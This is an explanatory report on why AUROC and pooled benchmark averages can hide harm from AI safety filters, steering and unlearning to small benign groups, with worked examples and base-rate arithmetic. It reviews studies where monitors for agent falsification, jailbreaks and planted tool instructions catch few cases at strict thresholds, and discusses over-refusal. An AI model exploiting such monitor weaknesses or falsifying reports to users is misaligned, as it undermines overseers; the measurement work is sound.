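# Why AUC scores and benchmark averages can hide rare harm from AI safety interventions

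## Safety interventions and the scores used to judge them

A safety intervention is any change a developer makes to stop an AI model from giving harmful help. The developer may put a filter around the model, train it to refuse, or edit the numbers inside it. Any of these can also make the model refuse legitimate requests or answer them worse, which researchers often call collateral damage.

In a small test from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the filter on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 let through all 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics but blocked all 15 on high-school biology.

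The summary scores that safety papers commonly report are poor at showing harm to small benign groups. A small benign group is a small share of legitimate requests with something in common, such as requests about high-school biology.

### What the interventions do

A filter is a separate detector that scores how harmful each request or reply looks and acts when the score passes a threshold. It can refuse the request or use a milder action called fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a filter with fallback, in which small AI systems called classifiers check for biology requests that the company wants to restrict. When a classifier detects one, a weaker model answers instead of Fable 5. A study that counts only refusals will record the fallback as a success, even though the user got a worse answer than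 they wanted. Some false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic describes a safety margin of very likely benign content that the filter blocks as a precaution.

Safety training changes the model itself. Developers show it harmful prompts together with refusals and adjust its weights (the numbers it learned in training) until it is likely to refuse such prompts. Each adjustment also changes the model's behaviour on other prompts, especially those it represents in a similar way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked this effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. During the early and middle phases of training, the probability of refusing even a normal prompt reached about 10%, when ideally it would have stayed near zero. Prompts that only sounded toxic stayed especially close to the toxic ones throughout. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) also found that models refuse benign queries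 more often when those queries are closer to cues the models have learned to refuse.

A false refusal, or over-refusal, occurs when a model declines a legitimate request. A standard example is refusing to help someone make a realistic prop knife for a play. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models refuse harmless queries even after training on correct labels, so bad labels need not be the cause.

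Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while handling a request, without changing its weights. The usual method, as described in *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026), starts with pairs of examples, one showing a behaviour such as refusal and the other its opposite. It records the activations for each example at one layer, then averages the differences within the pairs to get a vector *v*. At run time, it replaces the activation *h* at that layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the change. In its plain form, the method adds the same vector whatever the user has asked, so steering towards refusal also affects benign requests. In one of the paper's experiments, it cut the share of benign but risky-looking prompts that received full answers from 56% to 38%.

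Steering is also a commercial tool. In June 2026 Anthropic said that some safeguards on Fable 5 would limit the model's effectiveness through methods including steering vectors, and that these safeguards would not be visible to users (quoted in Willison, 2026). The company expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Unlearning is meant to remove a dangerous capability from a model's weights. One common method, gradient ascent, trains the model to get worse at predicting hazardous text. Other weight edits compute the change in a single step, without training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes unlearning as a targeted way to remove harmful capabilities, but cautions that current algorithms can be fragile and have unintended effects on other capabilities.

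Those effects arise because an edit to a layer's weights applies to every request the model processes. The layer multiplies an incoming activation *h* by a weight matrix *W*, so changing the matrix by Δ*W* changes the output by Δ*W* × *h*. A benign request is spared only if that product is zero or close to it. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, explains why this is hard to achieve for science and security work. Modelling a vaccine candidate and making a virus more transmissible involve the same vocabulary and much of the same reasoning, so the early and middle layers give the two tasks similar activations, and an edit aimed at one also affects the other. Some earlier methods protect benign activations from the edit, but they use generic web text or broad instruction data to choose which ones to protect. According to Ronchetti,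 this protects trivia and everyday coding but not the legitimate work closest to the hazard.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Filters are the easiest intervention to score, because each decision is either right or wrong. Suppose that 1,000 requests reach a filter, that 100 of them are harmful, and that the filter flags 135 in all. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
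| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful: 90 of 135, or 67%.
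- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all requests that are harmful: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

The false-positive rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are mistaken. Here the filter flags only one benign request in twenty, yet a third of its flags are wrong. Recall and the false-positive rate each use a single column of the table, so adding more benign requests of the same kind changes neither. Precision uses the row of flagged requests, which includes both harmful and benign ones, so it falls as harmful requests become rarer.

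The table does not show who sent the 45 benign requests. They may have come from 45 unrelated people, or they may be every question one biology class asked that day.

### From one threshold to a curve

The counts above hold for one threshold. Suppose the filter's scores run from 0 to 1 and it flags everything at 0.5 or higher. With a higher threshold, the filter flags fewer requests of both kinds, and with a lower one it flags more. Each threshold produces a new two-by-two table.

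| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 100) | Benign flagged (of 900) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 9 | 50% | 1% | 85% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 18 | 80% | 2% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 45 | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 97 | 180 | 97% | 20% | 35% |
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a filter's recall on the vertical axis against its false-positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the filter flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where the filter flags everything. If a filter guesses at random, its curve follows the diagonal between those corners, because it flags harmful and benign requests at equal rates. A perfect filter's curve goes straight up the left edge to 100% recall and then along the top.

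The area under this curve is the AUROC, which many papers shorten to AUC. It is 0.5 for random guessing, 1 for a perfect filter, and about 0.96 for the invented filter if straight lines join its points. The area also has a second, often more useful meaning, which *Resolving power* (Beam, 2023) explains. It is the probability that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random benign one. If someone repeatedly drew one harmful and one benign request from the thousand, the filter would score the harmful one higher about 96 times in 100.

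A precision-recall curve uses the same thresholds and tables, but plots recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical. Random guessing gives a flat line at the base rate, here 10%. The area under the curve, the AUPRC, is the average precision over all levels of recall. For the invented filter, it is about 0.76 if the precision at each threshold is weighted by the gain in recall there. The same filter has an area of 0.96 under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 0.5 instead of 0.1. Because precision depends on the base rate, an AUPRC measured on one mix of requests does not apply to a mix with a different base rate.

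A filter in service runs at one point on these curves, called its operating point. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) defines this as the false-positive and true-positive rates at the threshold in use. Companies often choose it by deciding how many ordinary conversations they are willing to interrupt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for several of Anthropic's filters so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's own traffic in a trial run.

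### Why researchers like scores without a threshold

AUROC and AUPRC are called threshold-free scores because they use the whole range of a detector's output without fixing a cut-off. The case for them is good. Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept to catch one more harmful request, and the detector's inventor usually cannot make that decision, because a homework tutor and a model with expert knowledge of viruses need different thresholds. As Beam notes, a threshold-free score lets each user adapt the detector to their own setting later.

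AUC also lets researchers compare detectors without choosing a cut-off. Detectors put their scores on different scales, so a cut-off of 0.5 may be strict for one and lax for another, and comparing them there would mostly compare the cut-offs. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) compared many kinds of attack on a surgical robot and many detector set-ups, and used AUC because any fixed threshold would have made each comparison harder to interpret. AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, so a laboratory can fill half its test set with harmful examples and still estimate the same quantity.

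AUC does not describe how a filter performs in use. The surgical-robot paper states that AUC "is not a deployment figure", since it can stay high even when a small fraction of clean inputs get very high scores. Many safety papers therefore report both a threshold-free score and results at specific thresholds. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) uses AUROC to measure the detector's quality independently of any threshold, and the rate of successful attacks to measure what happens at the threshold in use. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also reports recall at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, noting that benign prompts dominate realistic traffic and even modest error rates may make a safeguard unusable.

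Methods with similar AUROCs can differ widely in the share of harmful cases they detect at a low false-positive rate. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared ways of reading harmful intent from the activations of 12 models. Three methods trained on labelled examples had average AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, their average recall ranged from 61% to 80%.

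Safety training, steering and weight edits usually don't produce a detector score from which to plot a curve. To check for collateral damage, researchers run the changed model on general benchmarks, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects) or GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and see whether the average has dropped. This average is a pooled score, meaning that it combines results from all requests or tasks. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, reviewed a dozen earlier works on steering and found that in most of them, any checks for side effects measured fluency or benchmark performance. Only two covered, even in part, the behaviours closest to the one being changed. According to *PreUnlearn* (2026), most unlearning studies similarly report aggregate scores or a few spot checks, which often miss how damage spreads from the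 deleted material to related material.

### Three causes of hidden damage

Scores like these can hide harm to a small benign group for three reasons. First, AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use, so it can stay high while the filter does badly at the threshold actually used. Second, harmful requests are far rarer in real use than in most test sets, so a filter with a low false-positive rate in testing can still flag mostly legitimate requests in real use. Third, a pooled score averages the few people who lose a great deal with the many who lose nothing, so it hardly changes.

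## What AUROC averages, and why a small benign group barely moves it

AUROC is both an area and a ranking probability. The two agree because both average the same quantity over the benign requests. A small group of these requests contributes few terms to that average, so it has little effect on AUROC.

### From the area to the ranking probability

To draw the ROC curve, we sort the test requests by the filter's score and lower the threshold from the top, one request at a time. When the threshold passes a harmful request, recall rises and the curve steps upwards. When it passes a benign request, the false-positive rate rises by 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of benign requests, and the curve steps to the right. Each step to the right adds a strip of width 1/*n* to the area under the curve. The strip's height is the recall so far, which is the share of harmful requests that score higher than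 this benign one.

Call that share *a*(*b*) for a benign request *b*. Adding up the strips gives the whole area:

AUROC = (1/*n*) × Σ *a*(*b*), summed over all benign requests *b*

Since *a*(*b*) is the chance that a random harmful request outranks *b*, its average over all benign requests is the chance that a random harmful request outranks a random benign one. (A tie counts as half.) Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and three benign ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. One of the two harmful requests outranks the benign request at 0.7, and both outrank the other two, so the average is (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.83. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because five of the six are in the right order.

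*A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* explains that the area is also the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, equally weighted. If a developer can accept at most 1% false positives, 99% of the range being averaged comes from thresholds the developer would never use. A filter that caught nothing until its false-positive rate reached 1%, and everything from there on, would have an AUROC of 0.99.

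### Splitting the average by group

An average over benign requests can be worked out group by group. Average *a*(*b*) within each group, then weight each result by the group's size:

AUROC = Σ *w_g* × *A_g*, summed over all groups *g*

Here *w_g* is the group's share of benign requests, and *A_g* is the group's own AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request outranks a random benign request from that group. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, state this identity for risk scores like those courts and lenders use.

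The shares add up to 1, so the shortfall from a perfect score splits in the same way:

1 − AUROC = Σ *w_g* × (1 − *A_g*)

Each group lowers the overall AUROC by *w_g* × (1 − *A_g*). Since *A_g* cannot fall below zero, no group can lower it by more than *w_g*, the group's share of benign requests. If high-school biology makes up 0.5% of benign requests, a filter can rank every biology question above every harmful request and lose only 0.005 in AUROC.

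By the same equation, a group's AUROC, *A_g*, must be at least 1 − (1 − AUROC)/*w_g*. If the overall AUROC is 0.995, a group that makes up 5% of benign requests has an AUROC of at least 0.90. For a group of 1%, the minimum is 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and for a group of 0.5% or less, the minimum is 0. *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics*, a tutorial on medical tests, gives a rough guide that rates any AUC from 0.9 to 1.0 as excellent. With an AUC of 0.9, a tenth of all benign cases could rank above every positive one.

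*A_g* compares a group's benign requests with harmful requests from everywhere. An AUROC computed only from requests within the group can be high even when *A_g* is low. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, found such a case in an early version of Perspective, a filter for toxic online comments. The filter had an AUC of 0.98 at separating toxic from harmless test sentences that contained the word "homosexual". But when they compared the harmless sentences containing that word with toxic sentences from the rest of the test set, the AUC was 0.43, worse than guessing. The filter had raised the scores of all sentences containing the word, which kept them in the same order but put the harmless ones above toxic sentences about other people. A later version reached 0.91 on the same comparison.

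This second comparison is nearly the same as *A_g* but leaves out the group's own toxic sentences. The test set covered 50 identity terms. If each had an equal share of the harmless sentences, a term with a score of 0.43 would have lowered the pooled AUC by only about 0.011.

Some of the weights become even smaller when the harmful requests are also split by group. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) writes AUC as a sum over pairs of groups, each weighted by the number of harmful–benign pairs it contains. A science filter usually has the most trouble ordering pairs in which both requests concern the same subject. If a subject accounts for 1% of benign requests and 10% of harmful ones, only 0.1% of all pairs fall within that subject, and a filter that guessed at random on them would lose 0.0005 of AUROC.

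### Three filters with the same AUROC

To see how much these averages can hide, suppose that three filters each receive the same 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

- Filter A ranks 0.5% of benign requests, about 50,000, above every harmful one. These are all the high-school biology questions in the traffic. It ranks all other benign requests below every harmful one.
- Filter B ranks 0.5% of harmful requests, which is five of them, below every benign one. It ranks the other 995 above every benign request.
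- Filter C also ranks about 50,000 benign requests above every harmful one, but they are spread evenly, at 0.5% of each subject.

Filter A has an AUROC of 0 on biology, which has a share of 0.005, and an AUROC of 1 on every other subject, so its overall AUROC is 0.995. Filter C has an AUROC of 0.995 on each subject, and therefore overall. Under filter B, a random harmful request outranks a random benign one unless the benign one is among the five misranked requests, which also gives 0.995.

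Now suppose that the developer wants to catch 95% of harmful requests and sets each threshold accordingly.

| At 95% recall | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Benign requests blocked | about 50,000 | 0 | about 50,000 |
| Share of biology questions blocked | 100% | 0% | 0.5% |

Filter A has to block every biology question before it blocks the first harmful request, and fewer than 2% of the requests it flags are harmful. Filter B catches the required 950 harmful requests without blocking any benign ones. Filter C blocks as many benign requests as filter A, but it blocks one in 200 of a biology student's questions instead of all of them.

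AUROC does not depend on which threshold the developer chooses, as filters A and B show. Filter A's ROC curve runs along the bottom of the plot until the false-positive rate reaches 0.5%, then goes straight up to 100% recall. Filter B's goes straight up the left edge to 99.5% recall, then runs flat to the right edge. The area missing above A's curve is a tall, thin strip at the left, where the developer will set the threshold. The area missing above B's is a long, flat strip along the top, mostly at false-positive rates that nobody would accept. Both strips have an area of 0.005, so both filters have an AUROC of 0.995.

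Filters A and C have the same ROC curve because the curve records how many benign requests a filter flags, not which ones. AUROC and any other number calculated from the curve are therefore the same for both filters, and can't show whether the flagged requests come mostly from one group. Precision and recall use the same counts, so the area under the precision-recall curve differs between A and B but not between A and C.

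A filter can block every biology question and lower the pooled AUROC even less than Filter A does. Filter A ranks biology questions above all the harmful requests, but a score just above the threshold is enough to block them. Suppose another filter gives them all scores just above the 95%-recall threshold. About 95% of harmful requests still outrank each question, so biology's own AUROC is about 0.95. The filter blocks the whole subject, but the pooled AUROC falls by only 0.005 × 0.05, or 0.00025. By the same arithmetic, a filter with an AUROC of 0.995 could block a subject that makes up a tenth of all legitimate traffic.

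### What happens at strict thresholds

Some real detectors also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at the thresholds people use. Much of the evidence for this, and the best-known argument for changing the usual metric, comes from privacy research. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Like a filter, it gives each record a score and applies a threshold.

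*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) argues that researchers should judge these attacks by their recall at very low false-positive rates, such as 0.1% or less. It reasons that an attack that reliably exposes even a few people is a privacy breach, whereas one that does slightly better than chance on everyone exposes no one with confidence. The paper objects to AUC because it averages over all false-positive rates, and more than half of the score comes from rates above 50%, which are useless to an attacker.

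"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compared earlier attacks with its own, LiRA, on a model trained to classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. In the table below, balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses when half the records are from the training data.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Yeom et al. | 59.4% | 0.0% |
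| Long et al. | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack by Yeom and colleagues looks clearly better than the one by Long and colleagues until the false-positive rate has to be low. It predicts that a record was in the training data if the model's error on that record is small. Carlini and colleagues found that this prediction was right only 48% of the time for the 1% of records with the smallest errors, which the attack ranks as most likely to be in the training data, while the 1% with the largest errors were all correctly ruled out. Like filter A, the attack has many wrong cases at the top of its ranking, and its average comes from doing well further down.

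Two methods can also have the same AUC and very different recall. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) tests attackers who have a model's weights but do not know how its developers trained it. On CIFAR-10, the paper's method and a simpler one, which uses the size of the model's gradients, both had an AUC of 0.81. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the paper's method identified 2.76% of the training records, 25 times the simpler method's 0.11%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories, a rival method called RMIA had a higher AUC than the paper's method (0.97 against 0.95) but less than half its recall at the same false-positive rate (6.73% against 14.86%).

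According to Golbari and colleagues, recall at low false-positive rates has become the main measure in recent work on these attacks. Some papers, such as *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026), report it alongside AUC. The argument also applies to safety filters, because they too need a detector that works at the far left of the ROC curve, where false-positive rates are low. The difference is that a filter's false alarms affect legitimate users, rather than making a privacy attacker less sure of the result.

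Safety detectors have the same weakness. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, on AI agents doing everyday tasks such as handling email and shopping. The probe for falsification, where an agent tells the user something its own record of actions contradicts, had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, it caught all 37 runs that contained a falsification. It caught 21 of them (56.8%) at a 2% false-positive rate and only seven (18.9%) at 1%.

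With so few cases, those percentages are rough. The false-positive rates also look stricter than they are, because Zhang and colleagues set them per neutral turn of a conversation but counted recall per run. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would mean a false alarm in about 15% of honest runs of that length.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, stresses this difference between a rate per item and a rate per task. If a task gives a detector *n* independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability *p*, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 5% rate over ten chances comes to 40%. Gao tested several monitors with thresholds fixed in advance. One for spotting high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of them at a threshold intended for 5% false alarms.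 Another predicted whether an agent would follow harmful instructions planted in the results of its tools. It had an AUROC of 0.922 and, at its 5% threshold, caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. (Gao had set 40 cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion.)

Tests on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, gave similar results. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internals on four chat models. The highest AUROC, averaged over 12 types of jailbreak, was 0.962. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, no detector caught more than 42% of jailbreaks, again averaged over types.

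AUROC can also stay nearly constant while a deployed filter gets much worse. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged but can push many benign requests over a fixed threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tested probes whose thresholds were set to flag 1% of benign prompts, keeping the probes and thresholds fixed when the underlying model was updated. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058, so a developer who rechecked only AUROC would have missed the increase.

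### Scores for the thresholds people use

The simplest alternative to AUROC is recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The tester chooses the largest acceptable rate, say 1%, and sets the threshold so that 1% of benign test requests score above it. Recall is the share of harmful requests that score above that threshold.

Partial AUC keeps the idea of an area but limits it to part of the curve, usually from a false-positive rate of zero to the highest acceptable rate, *β*. If *r*(*x*) is the recall at false-positive rate *x*, then

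partial AUC = ∫ *r*(*x*) d*x*, taken from 0 to *β*

Dividing this area by *β* gives the average recall over the acceptable range. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* shows, in a more general form, that this average is also the probability that a random harmful request outranks a benign one drawn at random from the highest-scoring fraction *β* of benign requests. The easy benign requests score below that fraction, so they no longer affect the result.

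The raw area is awkward to read, because even a perfect filter scores only *β*. *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* gives a common correction:

standardised partial AUC = ½ × (1 + (partial AUC − *β*²/2) / (*β* − *β*²/2))

Random guessing gives a partial AUC of *β*²/2. After the correction, it scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1, as with the full AUROC. The partial AUC can also cover a range of recall instead of false positive rates, which suits a developer who has to catch at least 95% of harmful requests and wants to know how often the filter would then block legitimate ones. The software package *pROC* supports both versions.

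These scores separate the invented filters A and B, provided that the chosen rate is strict enough.

| Score | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Recall at 0.1% false positives | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Standardised partial AUC up to 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| Standardised partial AUC up to 1% | 0.75 | 0.998 | 0.75 |

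At a false-positive rate of 1%, filter A has slightly higher recall than filter B, even though A blocks every benign biology request. These make up only 0.5% of benign requests, so A can still stay within the limit. B still has the higher partial AUC up to 1%, because that measure includes the stricter thresholds at which A catches no harmful requests.

*The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons based on partial AUC may lack statistical power and that the result can depend heavily on the chosen range. In one comparison of CT scans read with and without the patient's history, the difference was statistically significant at a false-positive rate of 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

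Both scores depend on the few highest-scoring benign cases, so the test set needs many benign cases. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports that an automated screen for hazardous genetic designs had an AUROC of 0.988 and 72% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. About four of the test's 362 benign cases determined the 1% threshold, and the paper calls such a threshold unstable.

Gao gives a formula for the minimum number of benign cases. Suppose a tester sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent benign cases. The true false-positive rate exceeds a limit *α* only if all *m* cases fall outside the top fraction *α* of benign scores, which has a probability of at most (1 − *α*)^*m*. To keep that probability to 5% or less, the tester needs 59 benign cases for *α* = 5%, 299 for *α* = 1%, and 2,995 for *α* = 0.1%.

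Those cases must also resemble real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false positives on a tidy collection of written instructions, then applied them to real chatbot conversations. One detector's false positive rate on those conversations was 12% to 27%, depending on the model.

### When AUROC is good enough for comparing methods

Defenders of AUROC can reply that it was meant for comparing methods, not for describing a deployed filter. Borkan and colleagues made this case for their toxicity measures, noting that the choice of threshold can drastically change the results. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026), which presents a method for scoring whether a jailbreak really succeeded, similarly reports AUROC to check that the results do not depend on its chosen cut-off of 0.25.

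The reply holds when one method's ROC curve is at least as high as the other's at every false-positive rate. The method with the larger area then does at least as well at any threshold a user later chooses. The reply fails when the curves cross, as they do for filters A and B. B is better below a false-positive rate of 0.5% and A is slightly better above it, so their equal areas don't show which one a user needs. Anyone who can compute the areas already has the curves, so it is easy to check whether they cross. The jailbreak paper did a similar check by trying cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95. On one of its datasets, its method beat the strongest alternative at every cut-off tested.

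AUROC is also enough when the shape of the score distributions is known. If harmful and benign scores both follow bell curves of the same width, AUROC determines the ROC curve, and a value of 0.979 implies about 71% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Real scores often don't follow this pattern. The falsification probe in AgentDecept had that AUROC but caught 18.9%, though its mixed units make the comparison loose. In several cases, Tehabsim and colleagues also measured much lower recall than bell curves of equal width would predict.

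Sometimes nobody needs a threshold, because the scores only rank cases. Kallus and Zhou point out that hospitals and city inspectors use risk scores this way, to decide whom or what to attend to first. But if reviewers have time for only the first hundred cases, the hundredth case's score is in effect a threshold, and the order of the rest hardly matters.

Tehabsim and colleagues reasonably compromise by keeping AUROC as a secondary measure of ranking and judging a detector mainly by its results at strict thresholds. An AUROC of 0.995 can be evidence that one filter ranks requests better than another, but not that the filter won't flag legitimate users' requests.

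### What a fixed threshold still hides

Reporting results at the threshold in use cures only the blindness to thresholds. Filters A and C have identical entries in every row of the table of alternative scores, and would at any other threshold too. The overall false-positive rate is itself a weighted average over groups:

false-positive rate = Σ *w_g* × *F_g*

Here *F_g* is the share of group *g*'s benign requests that the filter flags. A stricter limit reduces the size of the group that a filter can block completely, but doesn't rule out such a group. At an overall rate of 0.1%, a filter can block every request on a subject that makes up one benign request in a thousand. In the invented traffic of 10 million, that is about 10,000 requests.

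Pooling groups and averaging over thresholds can each hide harm, and they need separate fixes. Carlini and colleagues measured performance at a fixed false-positive rate but pooled all the records. Borkan and colleagues separated the groups, so that errors on one could not be "drowned out by results from other groups", but averaged over all thresholds. A group's own AUROC can still be 0.95 while the filter blocks every request in the group.

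Gao describes a rule that deals with both by choosing a threshold that keeps even the worst-affected group within the false-alarm limit. Gao does not claim to meet that standard, because several groups in the agent test had too few cases to set or check a separate limit for each.

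## How rare harmful requests turn a low error rate into mostly false alarms

A filter's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on the base rate of harmful requests as well as on the filter's recall and false-positive rate. A developer who knows only the last two, even for every group of users, can't calculate precision. When harmful requests are very rare, almost all of a filter's flags can be wrong even if it flags only one benign request in 200.

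### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Suppose a filter receives *N* requests. Let *p* be the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. Then *pN* requests are harmful, and the filter flags *RpN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are benign, and it flags *F*(1 − *p*)*N* of those. Dividing the harmful requests flagged by all the requests flagged cancels *N* and gives the precision:

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

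This is a form of Bayes' theorem, which converts the chance of a flag given harm into the chance of harm given a flag. It is easier to use with odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *R* / *F*

The first factor on the right is the odds of harm before the filter acts, which depend only on the traffic. The second, *R*/*F*, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a flag indicates harm.

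Filter A in the earlier three-filter example ranks every high-school biology question above every harmful request. At 95% recall, its false-positive rate is 0.5%, so a flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 0.95/0.005, or 190. That is strong evidence, but if one request in 10,000 is harmful, the odds rise from 1 to 9,999 to only about 1 to 53. In traffic of 10 million requests, the filter flags 950 harmful ones and about 50,000 benign ones, so its precision is 1.9%.

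In a laboratory test with 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 benign ones sampled from the same traffic, filter A would flag 950 harmful requests and about five benign ones. Its precision would be 99.5%, much higher than in the real traffic, even though its recall, false-positive rate and AUROC would be the same.

| Harmful share of requests | Precision of filter A at 95% recall |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.5% |
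| 1 in 10 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9% |

The laboratory's five false alarms would all be on biology questions, but five errors in 2,000 requests are easy to dismiss. At a base rate of one harmful request in 10,000, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one benign request in 10,500, for half the flags to be correct.

The same effect occurs in medical and psychological testing. *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016) gives the example of a test with 87.5% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. A patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having the condition in a clinic where 1% of patients have it, and a 74% chance in a clinic where 25% do.

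People often overlook this effect, an error called the base-rate fallacy. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies in clinical practice* found signs of it in many surgeons' answers to test scenarios. In one scenario, a patient has a 5% chance of a broken scaphoid, a bone in the wrist. The patient then gets a positive result from a scan that detects 85% of breaks and gives a false positive for 25% of unbroken bones. The chance of a break is still only about 15%.

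### From psychological tests to computer intrusions

Psychologists were discussing the problem in the 1950s. Rosen used suicide to illustrate the limits on predicting any infrequent event in *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954). Meehl and Rosen extended the argument to psychological testing in general in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955).

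Clinicians at the time used test scores to help diagnose and treat patients. Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on base rates alone would. They could not check this for most published tests because, they wrote, base rates were "virtually never reported". According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they also noticed that colleagues confused a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy. Sensitivity means recall, and predictive accuracy here means precision. Someone making the same mistake with filter A would read its 95% recall as a 95% chance that a flagged request is harmful.

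Using "the base rates alone" means giving everyone the more common diagnosis. Vrieze calls this "betting the base rate" and illustrates it with a scale from the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire. When 45% of the people tested have the trait the scale measures, one cut-off classifies 82% of them correctly, while always guessing that the trait is absent is right 55% of the time. When only 16% have the trait, the scale is right 74% of the time and always guessing "absent" is right 84% of the time. A stricter cut-off raises the scale's accuracy to 84%, the same as guessing.

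Filter A fails this standard badly. In 10 million requests, it raises about 50,000 false alarms and misses 50 harmful requests, for a total of about 50,050 errors. Having no filter would produce only 1,000 errors, all of them missed harmful requests. But this comparison gives equal weight to a false refusal and a missed harmful request, which few developers would accept.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) brought the argument to computer security. An intrusion detection system searches a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site with one security officer and a few dozen computers that together write a million log entries a day. The site suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten entries, so 20 entries in a million, or one in 50,000, come from an intrusion.

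With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58% if it catches only 70% of them. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real even if the detector catches every intrusion, because the officer receives about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

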